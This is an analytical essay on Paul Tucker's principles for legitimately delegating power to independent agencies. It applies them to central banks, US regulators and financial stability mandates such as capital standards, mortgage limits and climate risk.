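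Tucker's version of the problem does not depend on central bankers being tempted to push output above normal, which Blinder and others doubt. Suppose inflation has run at 10% for years, a new policymaker promises to end it, and unions and employers agree pay rises that still assume 10%. In Tucker's telling, the policymaker gives in rather than cause a recession. The loss function from the commitment argument gives a similar result. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 0, so that the policymaker aims only for normal output, the best choice is inflation of about 6.7%, with output 3.3 points below normal. If each year's pay deals assume last year's inflation, inflation fades slowly and the lost output eventually adds up to 10% of a year's production. A stricter policymaker would lose the same total output, but sooner. If people had believed the promise, inflation could have ended without any loss of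 output.

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that the commitment argument had lost its force because inflation was by then too low rather than too high. Inflation has since come back, but Tucker's reply did not rely on that. He argued that elected politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus the economy needed after 2008, because low interest rates annoy savers, who vote. He also argued that people would not have trusted politicians to resist inflating away the public debt. His constitutional argument is that inflation works like a tax, so a president or prime minister who controlled the money supply could tax without asking the legislature. The American Interest praised this argument in its review of his book.

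The need for commitment alone would justify far too much delegation, because governments have trouble keeping promises in almost everything they do. Blinder once floated the idea of handing much more of government to bodies like the Fed. Tucker therefore checks the economists' design against values he thinks Western democracies already hold: democratic participation, the rule of law and the separation of powers. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay based on the book, he concludes that the public does not want independent agencies to make big choices about distribution or basic values.

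In his last step, Tucker argues that if an agency exists to hold a country to its own purposes, the country must have chosen those purposes in open debate, with the elected legislature at the centre. People must also be able to see whether the agency is serving those purposes, because otherwise its officials could not earn the reputation that Tucker relies on to keep them to the task.

### Whether to delegate: seven conditions

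Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, by the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, reprints the Principles from the book. They begin with the decision to delegate. A legislature should create an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if all of these hold:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. What society wants is reasonably stable, and the problem imposes a major cost on it.
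3. Politicians cannot credibly commit to a settled policy themselves.
4. The tools can be expected to work, and there is a community of experts outside the agency.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, about society's values, or about the balance of political power.
6. The legislature is able to oversee the agency's conduct and, separately, to judge whether the whole arrangement is working.
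7. Society can give officials enough esteem to hold them to the goal.

The reason to delegate is the need for commitment, and the other conditions limit what that need can justify. If a legislature cannot specify the goal, the officials will end up arguing about it. Tucker, who sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee for more than a decade, says its members did not discuss the objective, so when two of them disagreed, they knew they disagreed about the economy.

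Tucker requires the public's preferences, rather than experts', to be stable. This guards against the danger in Alesina and Tabellini's model that officials work hard on a goal the public has dropped. Almost nobody wants high and erratic inflation or more financial crises. But Americans disagree about environmental policy, so Tucker would leave it to politicians even where scientists agree. Opinion can also settle over time. Inflation ranked high among Americans' complaints in polls of the late 1970s, and Tucker thinks Paul Volcker could bring it down as Fed chair because President Carter had recognised the public's concern.

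The condition about tools matters because when officials' tools are unreliable, their record reflects luck as much as skill. Tucker doubts, for example, that anyone knows how much raising banks' capital requirements would slow lending a year or two later. Outside experts are best placed to tell skill from luck, and there have to be plenty of them. If a field had only two experts and one got the job, he says, public debate would consist of one person making policy and another criticizing it from outside.

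Tucker's concern about distribution is with what officials choose, not with every effect of their choices. Asset purchases pushed up asset prices and probably made the rich richer. They also protected insecure jobs, but did little for people in the middle who relied on modest savings. He accepts this because he does not believe central bankers deliberately chose which group to help. He would not accept a central bank that tried to support house prices in Alabama and hold them down in Manhattan. Critics reply that every interest rate decision redistributes something, which makes his distinction harder to maintain than it sounds.

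Legislators can fail at oversight because they have too many agencies to watch or too little time with each. Tucker thinks some European countries, possibly including his own, have more independent agencies than their parliaments can oversee. He also thinks the US House committee that questions the Fed chair is too big to do it well. If 70 members each had five minutes, a hearing would last almost six hours and nobody could pursue a point. He wants legislators to judge the delegation separately from the officials' performance, because officials can faithfully carry out a law that no longer makes sense.

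Wanting to be well regarded restrains officials, much as wanting to be re-elected restrains politicians. Officials who did not care what people thought of them could use their job security to pursue their own interests, or their friends'.

Tucker's wording makes all seven conditions necessary, and Cecchetti and Schoenholtz take him to regard them as sufficient too. The American Interest reads them as a guide to best practice and suggests that agencies rarely satisfy them. In his lecture, Tucker said that if an independent agency fails the conditions but could meet them under a better law, the legislature can fix the problem. If it could never meet them because its work is essentially about values or distribution, no redesign will make its independence legitimate. He also considers it a mistake for politicians to keep a task that an agency could properly do, because the country misses a chance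 to be better off.

### How to delegate: five precepts

Tucker's advice on drafting the law comes in five parts, which he calls design precepts.

The first principle covers purposes and powers. An agency's objective must be possible to monitor, and legislators and the public must be able to understand it. Tucker prefers an inflation target to a target for nominal GDP, the total value of what an economy produces at current prices, partly because shoppers notice prices and almost nobody knows what nominal GDP is. If an agency has several objectives, they should be lexicographic, or ranked in strict order, so that officials do not have to choose among them.

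The same precept limits the agency's powers. The agency's rules should restrict people's freedom no more than its purpose requires. It should not create crimes, prosecute them, or impose ruinous fines. In exchange, its officials get control of their tools, job security, and a budget that politicians do not reopen every year. Politicians may keep a power to overrule the agency if the law spells it out and they use it openly.

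The second precept covers procedures, above all who decides. Tucker wants a committee whose members each have one vote, serve long and overlapping terms, and owe their appointments to more than one elected politician. Open disagreement on a committee helps public debate, and colleagues can notice when a member starts pursuing a private goal. He thinks seven or nine members is about right, because a larger group comes under its chair's control and a smaller one falls into groupthink. He faults the Bank of England for not using a formal committee to make emergency lending decisions.

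A clear objective and a committee also reinforce each other. A president who appoints sympathetic officials can change policy easily when the law leaves the agency's aim open, but if the law fixes the aim, the new officials can change only how the agency pursues it.

Third, the agency should publish operating principles that explain how it plans to use its discretion. Outsiders can then compare each decision with these principles, which makes favouritism easier to spot. Tucker's example of bad practice is central banks' emergency lending before 2008. Under the fourth precept, on transparency, the agency should publish enough data and research for outsiders to test its forecasts and its claims about costs and benefits. An agency that helps write international standards should also open the proposals to debate at home.

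The last precept deals with emergencies, when an agency may reach the limit of its powers or find that it can legally do something legislators did not foresee. If it needs more power, Tucker wants the legislature to grant it, or ministers acting under a law, and he wants everyone to know whether the agency is still independent while it uses that power. He therefore sees nothing crazy in the American rule that the Fed needs the Treasury secretary's permission for emergency loans to firms other than banks. If the agency already has the power, its leaders should still try to consult elected politicians before using it, and he thinks the ECB should have done so.

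This duty to consult covers more than mission creep. The Bank of England's first asset purchases were not mission creep, but Tucker's precept would still have required the Bank to consult politicians before starting them. In effect the Bank did, since the Treasury agreed to cover any losses.

### Several missions, and the limits on speaking out

Tucker allows an agency more than one mission only if the missions are intrinsically connected, each would meet the seven conditions on its own, and combining them is expected to produce materially better results. Under this test, one agency could plausibly both supervise banks and lend to them in a panic, but it could not be responsible for both price stability and apprenticeships.

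Each mission then needs its own objective and its own committee. Most members should serve on only one committee, but a few should serve on all of them, and each committee should know what the others are debating. The missions are separated because officials with two jobs tend to favour the more visible one, an argument that comes from Wilson and from Holmstrom and Milgrom. Tucker gives the Fed under Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006, as an example. The Bank of England's separate committees for interest rates and financial stability follow his pattern closely, but he helped design the Bank's post-crisis powers, so the match is not independent evidence for his approach.

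The Principles end with an ethic of self-restraint that goes beyond the law. Tucker developed it in his lecture by comparing central bankers with generals and judges. Like generals, central bankers should privately advise ministers on policies that monetary stability depends on. They may repeat that advice in public, but only if they explain its link to their mandate and the link stands up to scrutiny. They should not keep pressing it, because unlike generals they cannot easily be dismissed. Like judges, they should accept criticism and say nothing specific about matters they may have to decide. They should not comment on subjects that merely interest them. Under these rules, Lagarde's call at Davos for governments to pursue reforms would be acceptable only if she tied it to price stability.

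David Marsh, reviewing the book for OMFIF in *Delegating power to the governors*, observed that Tucker practises this restraint himself, and wished Tucker had said more about the accidents and reorganisations he had been involved in.

### The Fed, the SEC and the CFPB

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz applied the Principles to three American agencies and made clear that the assessments were their own. Tucker has also assessed all three. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices financial markets. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which the Dodd-Frank Act created after the crisis, protects people who use loans and other financial products. Tucker calls an agency independent only if it controls its own tools, its policymakers have job security, and it does not depend on the legislature for an annual budget.

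| | Federal Reserve | SEC | CFPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent on Tucker's 2018 definition? | Yes | No, because Congress votes its budget each year | Yes |
| Tucker | "Half-pass" for its goal; clearer aims needed in banking | Rightly not fully insulated, but too close to politics for its part in financial stability | Too much power in one person, with vague goals |
| Cecchetti and Schoenholtz | Independence still justified, though practice falls short of the conditions | Consider moving its stability work elsewhere | Goals, policy and tools all unsettled |

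Cecchetti and Schoenholtz note that the Fed's goals have no ranking, but they think its public interpretation of them helps people monitor it. Tucker liked the Fed's 2012 statement of its goals too, but he objects that the Fed chose the 2% inflation target itself, with too little open debate. When he raised this, people told him that the Fed had consulted Congress privately, and he replied that the point was to discuss it publicly.

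When an inflation target is unpopular, it can matter who set it. In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then Fed chair, wanted to raise inflation from about 1% to 2%, and members of Congress could not see why. A Governor of the Bank of England in that position can say that the elected government set the target, but Bernanke could not.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think the Fed's emergency lending and asset purchases have put its legitimacy at greater risk than its interest rate decisions have. They would bar it from lending to firms it knows to be insolvent and restrict asset purchases likely to redistribute more. Tucker would ban loans to fundamentally bankrupt firms too, and would stop central banks from steering credit. All three want clearer goals for bank safety.

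The SEC has to protect investors, keep markets fair, orderly and efficient, and help firms raise capital, and no law specifies how to weigh these aims. Tucker's example is the 2017 change of administration, when the new chair planned to put more weight on raising capital and less on protecting investors. Tucker finds that perfectly reasonable, and he thinks it shows that the SEC chooses among public goals and should stay within reach of politics. He would also keep agencies out of criminal law, and the SEC's history shows why. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, citing his book, report that Congress made financial fraud a crime in 1934 but that insider trading became one only through the SEC's own actions decades later.

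Since the crisis, the SEC has also helped keep the financial system stable. Politicians may be tempted to favor lax regulation in this area because a booming market pleases voters and donors. Tucker would give securities regulators the same independence as a central bank for their stability work, under the same constraints. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz doubt that an agency can be insulated from politics for only part of its work, and suggest splitting the functions between agencies, as Britain did in 2012.

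Tucker objects to the CFPB's single director and its vague, conflicting goals. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz add that consumer protection is politically sensitive and that nobody has settled how Congress should judge the Bureau's performance. The Bureau's money came from the Fed rather than from Congress, yet after the 2016 election the president's budget director took over as acting head and changed its policies sharply. But Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think Congress helped the Fed by moving consumer protection out of it.

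### What American law requires

American constitutional law requires much less of Congress than Tucker does. Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it may let an agency fill in a law's details if the law supplies an "intelligible principle". The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) restated the test as requiring Congress to make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935 (Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, 2025).

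The dispute concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies have to pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the rate. The challengers called this a tax and argued that Congress had to set a numerical cap. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The law lets the Commission collect what is "sufficient" for the programme, which sets a floor and a ceiling, and it defines whom the programme serves and which services it subsidises. The Court added that a numerical cap might leave an agency with almost unlimited power, while a standard in words could bind it tightly.

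That last point also applies to Tucker's monitorable objective, since a cap of a trillion dollars would be easy to monitor but would constrain nobody. But the legal test asks judges whether an agency has stayed within some limit, while Tucker's test is whether the public can tell if it has succeeded. His lecture listed American mandates that fail his test, including charges that are "just and reasonable", air quality with an "adequate margin of safety", and the "safety and soundness" of banking groups.

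Tucker would like a stricter version of the doctrine for independent agencies alone, based on a political norm that the Court would feel bound to respect. The Court has shown little sign of moving in that direction. It last struck down a delegation under the test some 90 years ago, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. In June 2026 it declined a case about refrigerant rules that could have revived the doctrine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026).

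The U.S. Supreme Court has instead weakened agencies' independence. In *Seila Law* (2020), it refused to protect the CFPB's director from being fired at will. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held on 29 June that the president may also fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected them. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the job protection of Fed governors by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history, treating the Fed as heir to the national banks that Congress chartered in the country's early decades. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

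Tucker's definition of independence includes job security, so for now the Fed is the only one of the three agencies in the table that can meet it. The Court's reasoning partly resembles his, since the majority thought the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy. But the Court's test depends on an agency's historical lineage. The Fed has passed it even though its mandate doesn't rank its goals, and a new agency with a single, perfectly checkable goal would probably fail.

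### Where the premises are weakest

Whether preferences count as settled depends heavily on how one states them. Nearly everyone opposes financial crises, but a legislature cannot infer from that how much lending or growth to give up to prevent them. Nearly everyone also favours clean air. When Tucker contrasts inflation with climate policy, he compares a general wish with a detailed dispute, which exaggerates the difference.

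Tucker does not claim to have a neutral test for whether a preference is settled. In his essay he argues that only politics can determine what counts as politics, so the decision has to come from public debate. But this lets politicians who want to be rid of a task declare that the public has made up its mind. His own precepts suggest a better check. A preference is settled only if legislators can agree on a measurable standard and a ranking of goals, and keep to them when power changes hands. By this check, New Zealand's two changes of mandate show that it had settled on price stability but not on how employment ranks beside it.

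Legislators also seem unlikely to write clear goals, and Tucker himself gives many of the reasons. He says Congress has powerful incentives to delegate without setting clear objectives, and the Supreme Court has incentives to let it. American laws are hard to pass and change, so vague wording lasts. In antitrust, where the statutes are very vague, judges rather than legislators made the switch from the Harvard School, which was wary of concentrated markets, to the more permissive Chicago School.

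Tucker replies that the present system fits politicians' incentives but not their societies' values, so a political norm has to close the gap and legislators need to "step up". This is the least convincing part of his case, because the norm would have to work against the interests of the people who must follow it. It also relies on legislators to oversee agencies calmly. The American Interest points to the "Audit the Fed" campaign, whose bill had 320 co-sponsors in the House at one point in 2009. Congress ordered an audit and made the Fed name the firms it had helped, but the campaign continued because some of its leaders wanted to abolish the Fed.

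Still, politicians do sometimes limit their own power. Britain's Labour government made the Bank of England independent in 1997, and Tucker explains the decision by party competition. Voters trusted the left less with inflation, so Labour gained by removing the issue from party politics, while the Conservatives had stood to gain from Labour's mistakes. If he is right, politicians set clear mandates when their party needs the public to believe a promise, and urging them to do so has little effect. He also suggests that Congress could copy Britain by authorising the Treasury secretary to set the Fed's target, which would spare legislators from agreeing on a number.

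The claim that esteem binds officials leaves open whose esteem they want. A review in The American Interest describes the bank capital rules that came out of international meetings of central bankers in Basel, Switzerland, before 2008. The rules let banks use their own risk models, and the banks predictably underestimated the risk. The review says the experts who wrote the rules came largely from the industry they were regulating and had each other's approval. Tucker concedes that central bankers come closer than almost any other group to being a transnational elite. If officials' reputations depend on a small circle, concern for reputation may bind them to its views.

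Tucker thinks central bankers care about their public as well as their professional reputation, and that a mandate can make use of this if people can see whether officials have met it. He does not assume that central bankers are especially virtuous. He wants the Fed chair to give important speeches in Nebraska or Louisiana rather than at the Economic Club of New York. He also admits that the regard for reputation "can erode", and that none of his scheme would work if it did.

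Esteem motivates officials best where the results are public, as they are with monthly inflation figures. Bank supervisors have argued that they cannot publish the condition of the firms they watch, so legislators learn how well the supervisors did only after a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it inconsistent with democratic values.

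## Financial stability: a goal that is hard to check

Financial stability is the financial system's ability to keep providing its core services, mainly payments, credit and insurance, under stress. It is harder to check than inflation, partly because supervisors are secretive. Another reason is that a stability agency succeeds when no crisis happens, and outsiders cannot tell whether that was due to the agency or to luck.

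### What twenty quiet years prove

*An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), by the Basel Committee, the group of bank supervisors that writes international rules for banks, put the historical frequency of banking crises in any given country at one every 20 to 25 years, or a 4% to 5% chance each year. If an agency set out to cut that chance from 5% to 1%, it would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a crisis if it succeeded, and a 36% chance if it achieved nothing. The country would need 59 years without a crisis before the chance of such a long run under an agency that achieved nothing fell below 5%. A crisis would not prove failure either, because even a successful agency would have an 18% chance of at least one in 20 years.

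Officials who set interest rates find out fairly soon when they have made a mistake, because wages and prices move the wrong way. Tucker (2016) argues in *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes* that financial stability policymakers do not yet know which figures would reveal their mistakes. Even the direction of a policy's effect can be unclear. If an agency makes banks hold more capital, investors may conclude that it knows something alarming, and credit becomes scarcer. But if investors had already spotted the danger, they may be relieved that the agency is acting, and credit becomes easier to get.

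The secrecy covers some rule-making as well as the condition of individual firms. Money and Banking points out that American officials have to work on many of the rules with foreign regulators in closed meetings. Tucker once accepted supervisors' case for secrecy, but he now thinks that if supervision really had to be secret, ministers should control it, or a few legislators should oversee it in private, as they do with intelligence agencies.

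### How a new subject gets in

A financial stability mandate is easy to stretch because it is hard to check. The usual argument is that an activity may cause losses and the losses may spread, so the activity falls within the mandate. For example, heavy gamblers miss loan payments, and their lenders lose money. A lender in trouble may sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and frightens other lenders' creditors. A stability committee could therefore claim that betting shops fall within its mandate.

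Every step in that argument is true, but "may" doesn't specify how often or how much. Suppose a country's banks have £100bn of capital and gambling costs them £0.5bn in a bad year. They would lose 0.5% of their capital, which would not come close to stopping any core service. But a committee told only to protect "stability" has no threshold to compare that loss with, so it cannot rule out gambling as a threat, or obesity, divorce and bad schools, which also cause some people to default.

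A central bank can also stretch a price stability mandate, as the apprenticeship bonds showed, but it would face awkward questions within months if it neglected inflation, whereas a financial stability committee might focus on gambling without ever being questioned about it.

Courts are unlikely to stop this, because a judge would have to find it unreasonable to think that gambling might cause losses, and that belief is reasonable. Legislators could object, but they cannot see the evidence about firms, and ministers may be glad to share the blame.

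Banning committees from taking up new subjects would be worse. Before 2008, investors treated bundles of mortgages as safe, and short-term lending markets that relied on them froze in the summer of 2007. A committee limited to dangers already recognized would have had no authority to investigate those bundles. The remedy has to let a committee examine any subject while limiting what it may do in response.

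### Tucker's remedy: say how much resilience

Tucker separates two kinds of harm. In a boom, people and firms borrow too much and money flows into poor investments. In a bust, the financial system may stop working. He would make an independent agency responsible for preventing a financial collapse, because a collapse does more damage and because he thinks nobody knows enough to fine-tune credit.

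The agency's goal would then be a resilience standard, a stated level of stress that the system must withstand while still providing its core services. Setting it requires a tolerance for crises, a model of how losses spread through the system and who could replace failed firms, and an estimate of the frequency and size of shocks. The tolerance can vary by service. A society might insist that payments never stop but accept that insurance will occasionally be hard to buy. The aim of reform is to make crises less severe, which Tucker compares to moving to a better circle of Dante's hell.

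Experts can study how losses spread and how often shocks arrive, but only elected politicians can legitimately choose or approve how much risk of crisis to tolerate. Nobody knows whether eliminating the risks that lead to crises would make a country poorer, so deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of growth is a value judgment. Tucker is more relaxed about central banks defining price stability, because most monetary economists see no long-run trade-off between inflation and growth.

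In practice, politicians' approval is limited. European governments and the European Parliament put the Basel bank rules into EU law, while in the United States the elected president's role was to endorse them at a G20 summit in 2010. Tucker accepts this as indirect democratic approval. He also thinks countries need a common minimum standard, because one country's weak banks endanger another's. But leaders who approve a package of rules at a summit do not debate how many crises their voters would tolerate, and a shared standard leaves each legislature less to decide.

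The agency next works out what the standard requires of each kind of firm, so that no sector threatens stability more than any other. A commercial bank that handles payments may need more capital than a credit fund with similar loans, because people can do without the fund for a while. A firm's activities matter more than its legal form. A fund that lets investors withdraw their money at short notice but holds assets that are hard to sell can suffer a run just as a bank can, and Tucker asks why it should not have to hold similar reserves of easily sold assets.

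Firms will try to look safer than they are, or to stay outside the rules. Tucker compares the system's resilience to a village's common grazing land, which each farmer has a reason to overuse when nobody is watching. Supervisors therefore have to look for hidden risks as well as check compliance. When risk-taking in markets becomes reckless, the agency should temporarily raise its requirements to keep the system as resilient as before. Since doing nothing is tempting and easy to overlook, he would make the agency set its main requirements at fixed intervals and publish its reasons, even for leaving them unchanged.

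Problems that don't threaten the financial system's survival stay with elected government. If households or firms borrow so much that the economy will be weak for years, but the financial system would survive, the stability agency has no authority to act for that reason alone. Tucker compares this to a government that borrows too much. Nobody expects a financial regulator to fix the budget, only to make sure that banks can bear the consequences.

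This rule does more than the tolerance to block the chain of reasoning. The agency could still treat gambling as evidence about losses and respond by requiring another £0.5bn of capital, but it could not close a betting shop. Officials who disliked an industry could still exaggerate its risks to deprive it of credit, because a capital requirement makes the loans it covers more expensive. The agency would have to publish its loss estimates for anyone to catch this.

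### Reading a capital requirement off a tolerance

Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Regulators usually express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts in full and a safe one in part. The Basel Committee averaged six models to estimate the chance of a banking crisis at different levels of capital. The table uses those estimates to show the level of capital that corresponds to each crisis frequency politicians might tolerate.

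| Tolerated frequency of crises | Chance per year | Capital ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| About one in 22 years | 4.6% | 7% |
| About one in 50 years | 1.9% | 9% |
| One in 100 years | 1.0% | 11% |
| One in 200 years | 0.5% | 13% |
| About one in 330 years | 0.3% | 15% |

If a legislature chooses to accept one crisis a century, the capital requirement is 11%. The legislature would also want to know what higher capital would cost the economy. The Committee estimated that each extra percentage point of capital permanently lowers output by about 0.09%, because banks charge more for loans. It called its cost estimates close to an upper bound, since they assume that banks pass the whole expense on to borrowers.

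The value of the extra safety depends on how much damage a crisis does, and the Committee found that studies disagree widely about this. The median loss is 19% of a year's output in studies that treat the damage as temporary, 63% across all comparable studies, and 158% in studies that allow for permanent damage. At 63%, raising the ratio from 12% to 13% is worthwhile because it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.2 points, which saves about 0.13% of output a year. The next point saves only about 0.06%, less than it costs. The same calculation supports a ratio of 10% if a crisis costs 19% of a year's output, and at least 15%, the top of the Committee's range, if it costs 158%.

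Officials cannot use these calculations to choose the ratio by net benefit alone, because the choice also depends on how much society dislikes risk. The Committee noted that a society that dislikes risk would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they insure their houses. How much more is a matter of preference, and only elected politicians are entitled to decide it.

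The capital ratio banks need also depends on other rules. Three of the models can account for banks' holdings of easily sold assets. For a crisis chance of no more than 1% a year, they imply capital of 12% if these holdings don't change, 11% if banks meet the liquidity standard the Committee was then proposing, and 9% if banks hold 50% more of these assets. If a legislature sets the acceptable chance of a crisis, the agency can adjust the capital ratio when other rules change, whereas a legislature that set the ratio itself would have to change the law each time.

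The Committee warned that its study did not recommend any particular level. In a more recent calculation, published in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for banks' capital requirements from 14% to 13%. This figure is not comparable with those in the table because it uses a broader measure of capital (Tier 1) and newer risk weights. The Financial Policy Committee said that some banks had become less important to the system, that banks' assets had become less risky on average, and that regulators now measured risk better. It weighed the effects of capital on growth, but did not start from a frequency of crises that Parliament had approved.

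### The test case: how much a household may borrow

Mortgages are a hard case for this division of labour, because reckless home lending has caused many banking crises and almost everyone has an opinion about who should be able to buy a house. An agency could forbid households to borrow more than a certain multiple of their income or share of the home's value. Tucker doubts that unelected officials should have that power, because such limits ban loans that some people understand and want, and can turn into regional policy. When New Zealand's central bank tried to restrain a property boom, it ended up with measures only for Auckland. It consulted the finance minister first, which Tucker thinks was necessary.

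Suppose a lender has £100bn of mortgages, and in a severe slump would lose 6% on loans that are very large relative to the borrower's income and 1% on the rest. If large loans make up 15% of the total, it would lose £1.75bn. If they make up 40%, it would lose £3bn. An agency responsible for resilience could require another £1.25bn of capital to cover the difference, or limit the lender's share of large loans. Either would keep the lender resilient without forbidding any household to borrow. In his 2018 lecture, Tucker therefore judged across-the-board caps on borrowers disproportionate.

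The Bank of England took the less intrusive route in 2014 by limiting large loans to 15% of each lender's new mortgages. Tucker thinks it could do so without formally consulting ministers. The two routes differ less for an applicant refused because a lender has used up its quota, but the lender, rather than the state, still chose whom to refuse.

A stronger criticism is that households can cause a recession without missing a single loan payment. If they have borrowed heavily, they may cut other spending to keep their homes, and shops and restaurants then lay people off. Tucker's agency could count any resulting loan losses, but it could not act to prevent the recession itself. He admits this gap, and observes that most advanced economies have never clearly given anyone the job of preventing excessive private debt. He would give it to elected politicians, who have little reason to want it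 because cheap mortgages are popular. The need for commitment is a reason to choose an independent agency instead, but the job also affects who can buy a home. Tucker's conditions therefore leave it with ministers, even though an agency might have prevented some recessions.

### Two committees whose remits keep moving

Britain and the United States have both created committees to watch the whole financial system. Britain's Financial Policy Committee is closer to Tucker's model. Its first objective is to protect and enhance financial stability, and it supports the government's economic policy only where this doesn't conflict with that objective. The statute also bars it from acting in ways it thinks would seriously harm the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth. The committee therefore has to judge how far it can pursue resilience before the harm to growth becomes too great.

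The statutory ranking has stayed the same, but Chancellors' letters have shifted the emphasis. In *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2021), the Chancellor treated protecting stability as the committee's main contribution to growth. In the 2024 letter of the same title, Rachel Reeves, the next government's Chancellor, asked the committee to look for ways finance could add to growth without undermining stability. In her 2025 letter, also of that title, she expected it to play "an active role" in her plan for the financial sector, asked it to support home ownership, sustainable finance and livelier capital markets, and welcomed its loosening of the 2014 mortgage limit. In his 2026 letter, John Healey instructed the committee that it "should target" access to home ownership.

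The list of dangers has also grown. Reeves asked the committee to treat cyber attacks and climate change as relevant to stability, and to consider risks from artificial intelligence and the loss of nature. The case for including them varies in strength. A cyber attack could stop payments in an afternoon, whereas damage to nature would reach banks slowly, through many other losses. On nature, she asked only that the committee consider whether the risks were material, which is the right question for all of them. A resilience standard would give the committee a benchmark for answering it.

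In its reply, the Bank of England (2025) said that the committee contributes to growth primarily by pursuing stability. But the committee published its lower capital benchmark on 2 December, six days after Reeves had written that its review should find the best balance of "resilience, growth and competitiveness". The review was already under way and the committee gave technical reasons, so the timing does not show that it gave in to pressure. The Bank of England acknowledged, however, that the new 13% benchmark was toward the low end of the range likely to be best for growth. Choosing the low end means accepting somewhat more risk. If Parliament had approved a tolerable level of crisis risk, outsiders could tell whether the committee had changed its estimate of the risk or its willingness to accept it.

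The American counterpart, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, brings regulators together under the Treasury secretary. Tucker notes that Congress left most of the powers with the existing agencies when it set up the Council after the crisis. The Council's strongest power is to place a firm that is not a bank under the Fed's supervision. In 2013 and 2014 it did this to the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and to GE Capital, a lender. A federal judge overturned the decision on MetLife in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the Council had released the other three.

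Since then, the Council's aims have changed with the presidency. In 2019, under President Trump, it adopted guidance that favoured looking at risky activities before singling out firms, and required a cost-benefit analysis before singling out any firm. Under President Biden, it called climate change an emerging threat to financial stability in 2021 and dropped the cost-benefit requirement in 2023. In the Council's 2025 annual report, Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, argued that burdensome regulation can hold back growth and so undermine stability. This is the same reasoning as in the gambling example, with regulation as X.

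Congress did not redefine stability during any of these changes. Tucker warned that when a minister heads the stability authority, politicians' preferences may shift between setting a standard and applying it. The Council has no standard, so its preferences can shift without anyone having to announce it. In Britain, ministers at least set out their changes in a public letter, and the law makes those changes secondary to stability.

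### Is the number false precision?

A fair objection to a resilience standard is that nobody knows the chance of a banking crisis to within a tenth of a percentage point. The Basel Committee called the rate at which extra capital reduces crises "very hard to pin down with confidence". Its models rely on past crises, which are rare, and on converting one measure of capital into another. Banks might also respond to higher requirements by taking risks that supervisors cannot see. A legislature that voted for a standard of one crisis a century might therefore expect a result that no agency can deliver.

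A precise capital ratio can also hide changes in how well banks are protected. Since the start of 2016, average risk weights at British banks have fallen by 7½ percentage points. According to the Bank of England, the old 14% benchmark therefore required about £60bn less capital than it would have without the fall. The Financial Policy Committee thinks this is how the system should work, because safer assets need less capital. But if some banks have only become better at making assets look safe, the same ratio now provides less protection.

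Every capital requirement implies some tolerance for crises, even if no one has chosen a number, and Tucker wants that tolerance stated so that people can argue about it. The tolerance expresses what a society is willing to risk, so it can be definite even when estimates of the risk are rough. A stated tolerance such as "one crisis a century" gives an agency a reason to ask for more capital when it estimates that the risk has risen, and gives legislators a reason to ask why when it accepts less. The agency should publish a range of estimates, and legislators should not treat the frequency of crises as a result they can check.

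It is easier to check whether banks could withstand a particular slump than whether the whole financial system is stable. Regulators run stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a hypothetical slump, and publish both the scenario and each bank's results. A standard could therefore require banks to be able to keep lending through a specified shock, such as a fall in output and house prices of a given size. Money and Banking favors a measure called GDP at Risk, which estimates how far output could fall in a bad but plausible outcome. This measure is closer to what the public cares about but depends more heavily on models.

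Under a stability mandate, stress tests are the nearest thing to the monthly inflation figure, but they have limits. Regulators keep their models secret so that banks cannot game them, which makes it easier for outsiders to dispute the severity of the shock than the calculation of the losses. The Bank of England has also cut its main test from every year to every second year to reduce the burden on banks.

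## Climate change: three routes into a central bank's mandate

Regulators have run stress tests for climate change as well as for slumps, and critics cite the climate tests as an example of mission creep. Climate change can come within a central bank's mandate by three legal routes. It may threaten the banks that the central bank supervises, or the central bank's own assets. It may push up prices. Or it may be a government priority that the law requires the central bank to support. Central bankers have sometimes defended one measure by two of these routes, which makes its purpose unclear.

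### Climate as a risk to banks

Climate change can cost a bank money through physical risk, such as floods that lower the value of mortgaged houses, and through transition risk, meaning losses from the move away from fossil fuels. For example, a sharp rise in the price of carbon permits could leave the owner of a coal plant unable to repay its loans. Supervisors already have to check that banks can survive losses of any kind, so they don't need a new goal to ask banks about climate risks.

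Eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System in December 2017 to work on such risks, and it had 143 members by January 2025, according to NGFS (2025). Many members have asked banks to measure and disclose their exposure, and some have run stress tests. In May 2022 the Bank of England published the results of its first climate exercise for large banks and insurers, which looked 30 years ahead. In its scenarios, climate losses reduced the firms' annual profits by an average of roughly 10% to 15%. In the ECB's exercise that July, 41 banks projected combined losses of about €70bn from short-term shocks, which the ECB thought was much too low because the banks' data and models were poor.

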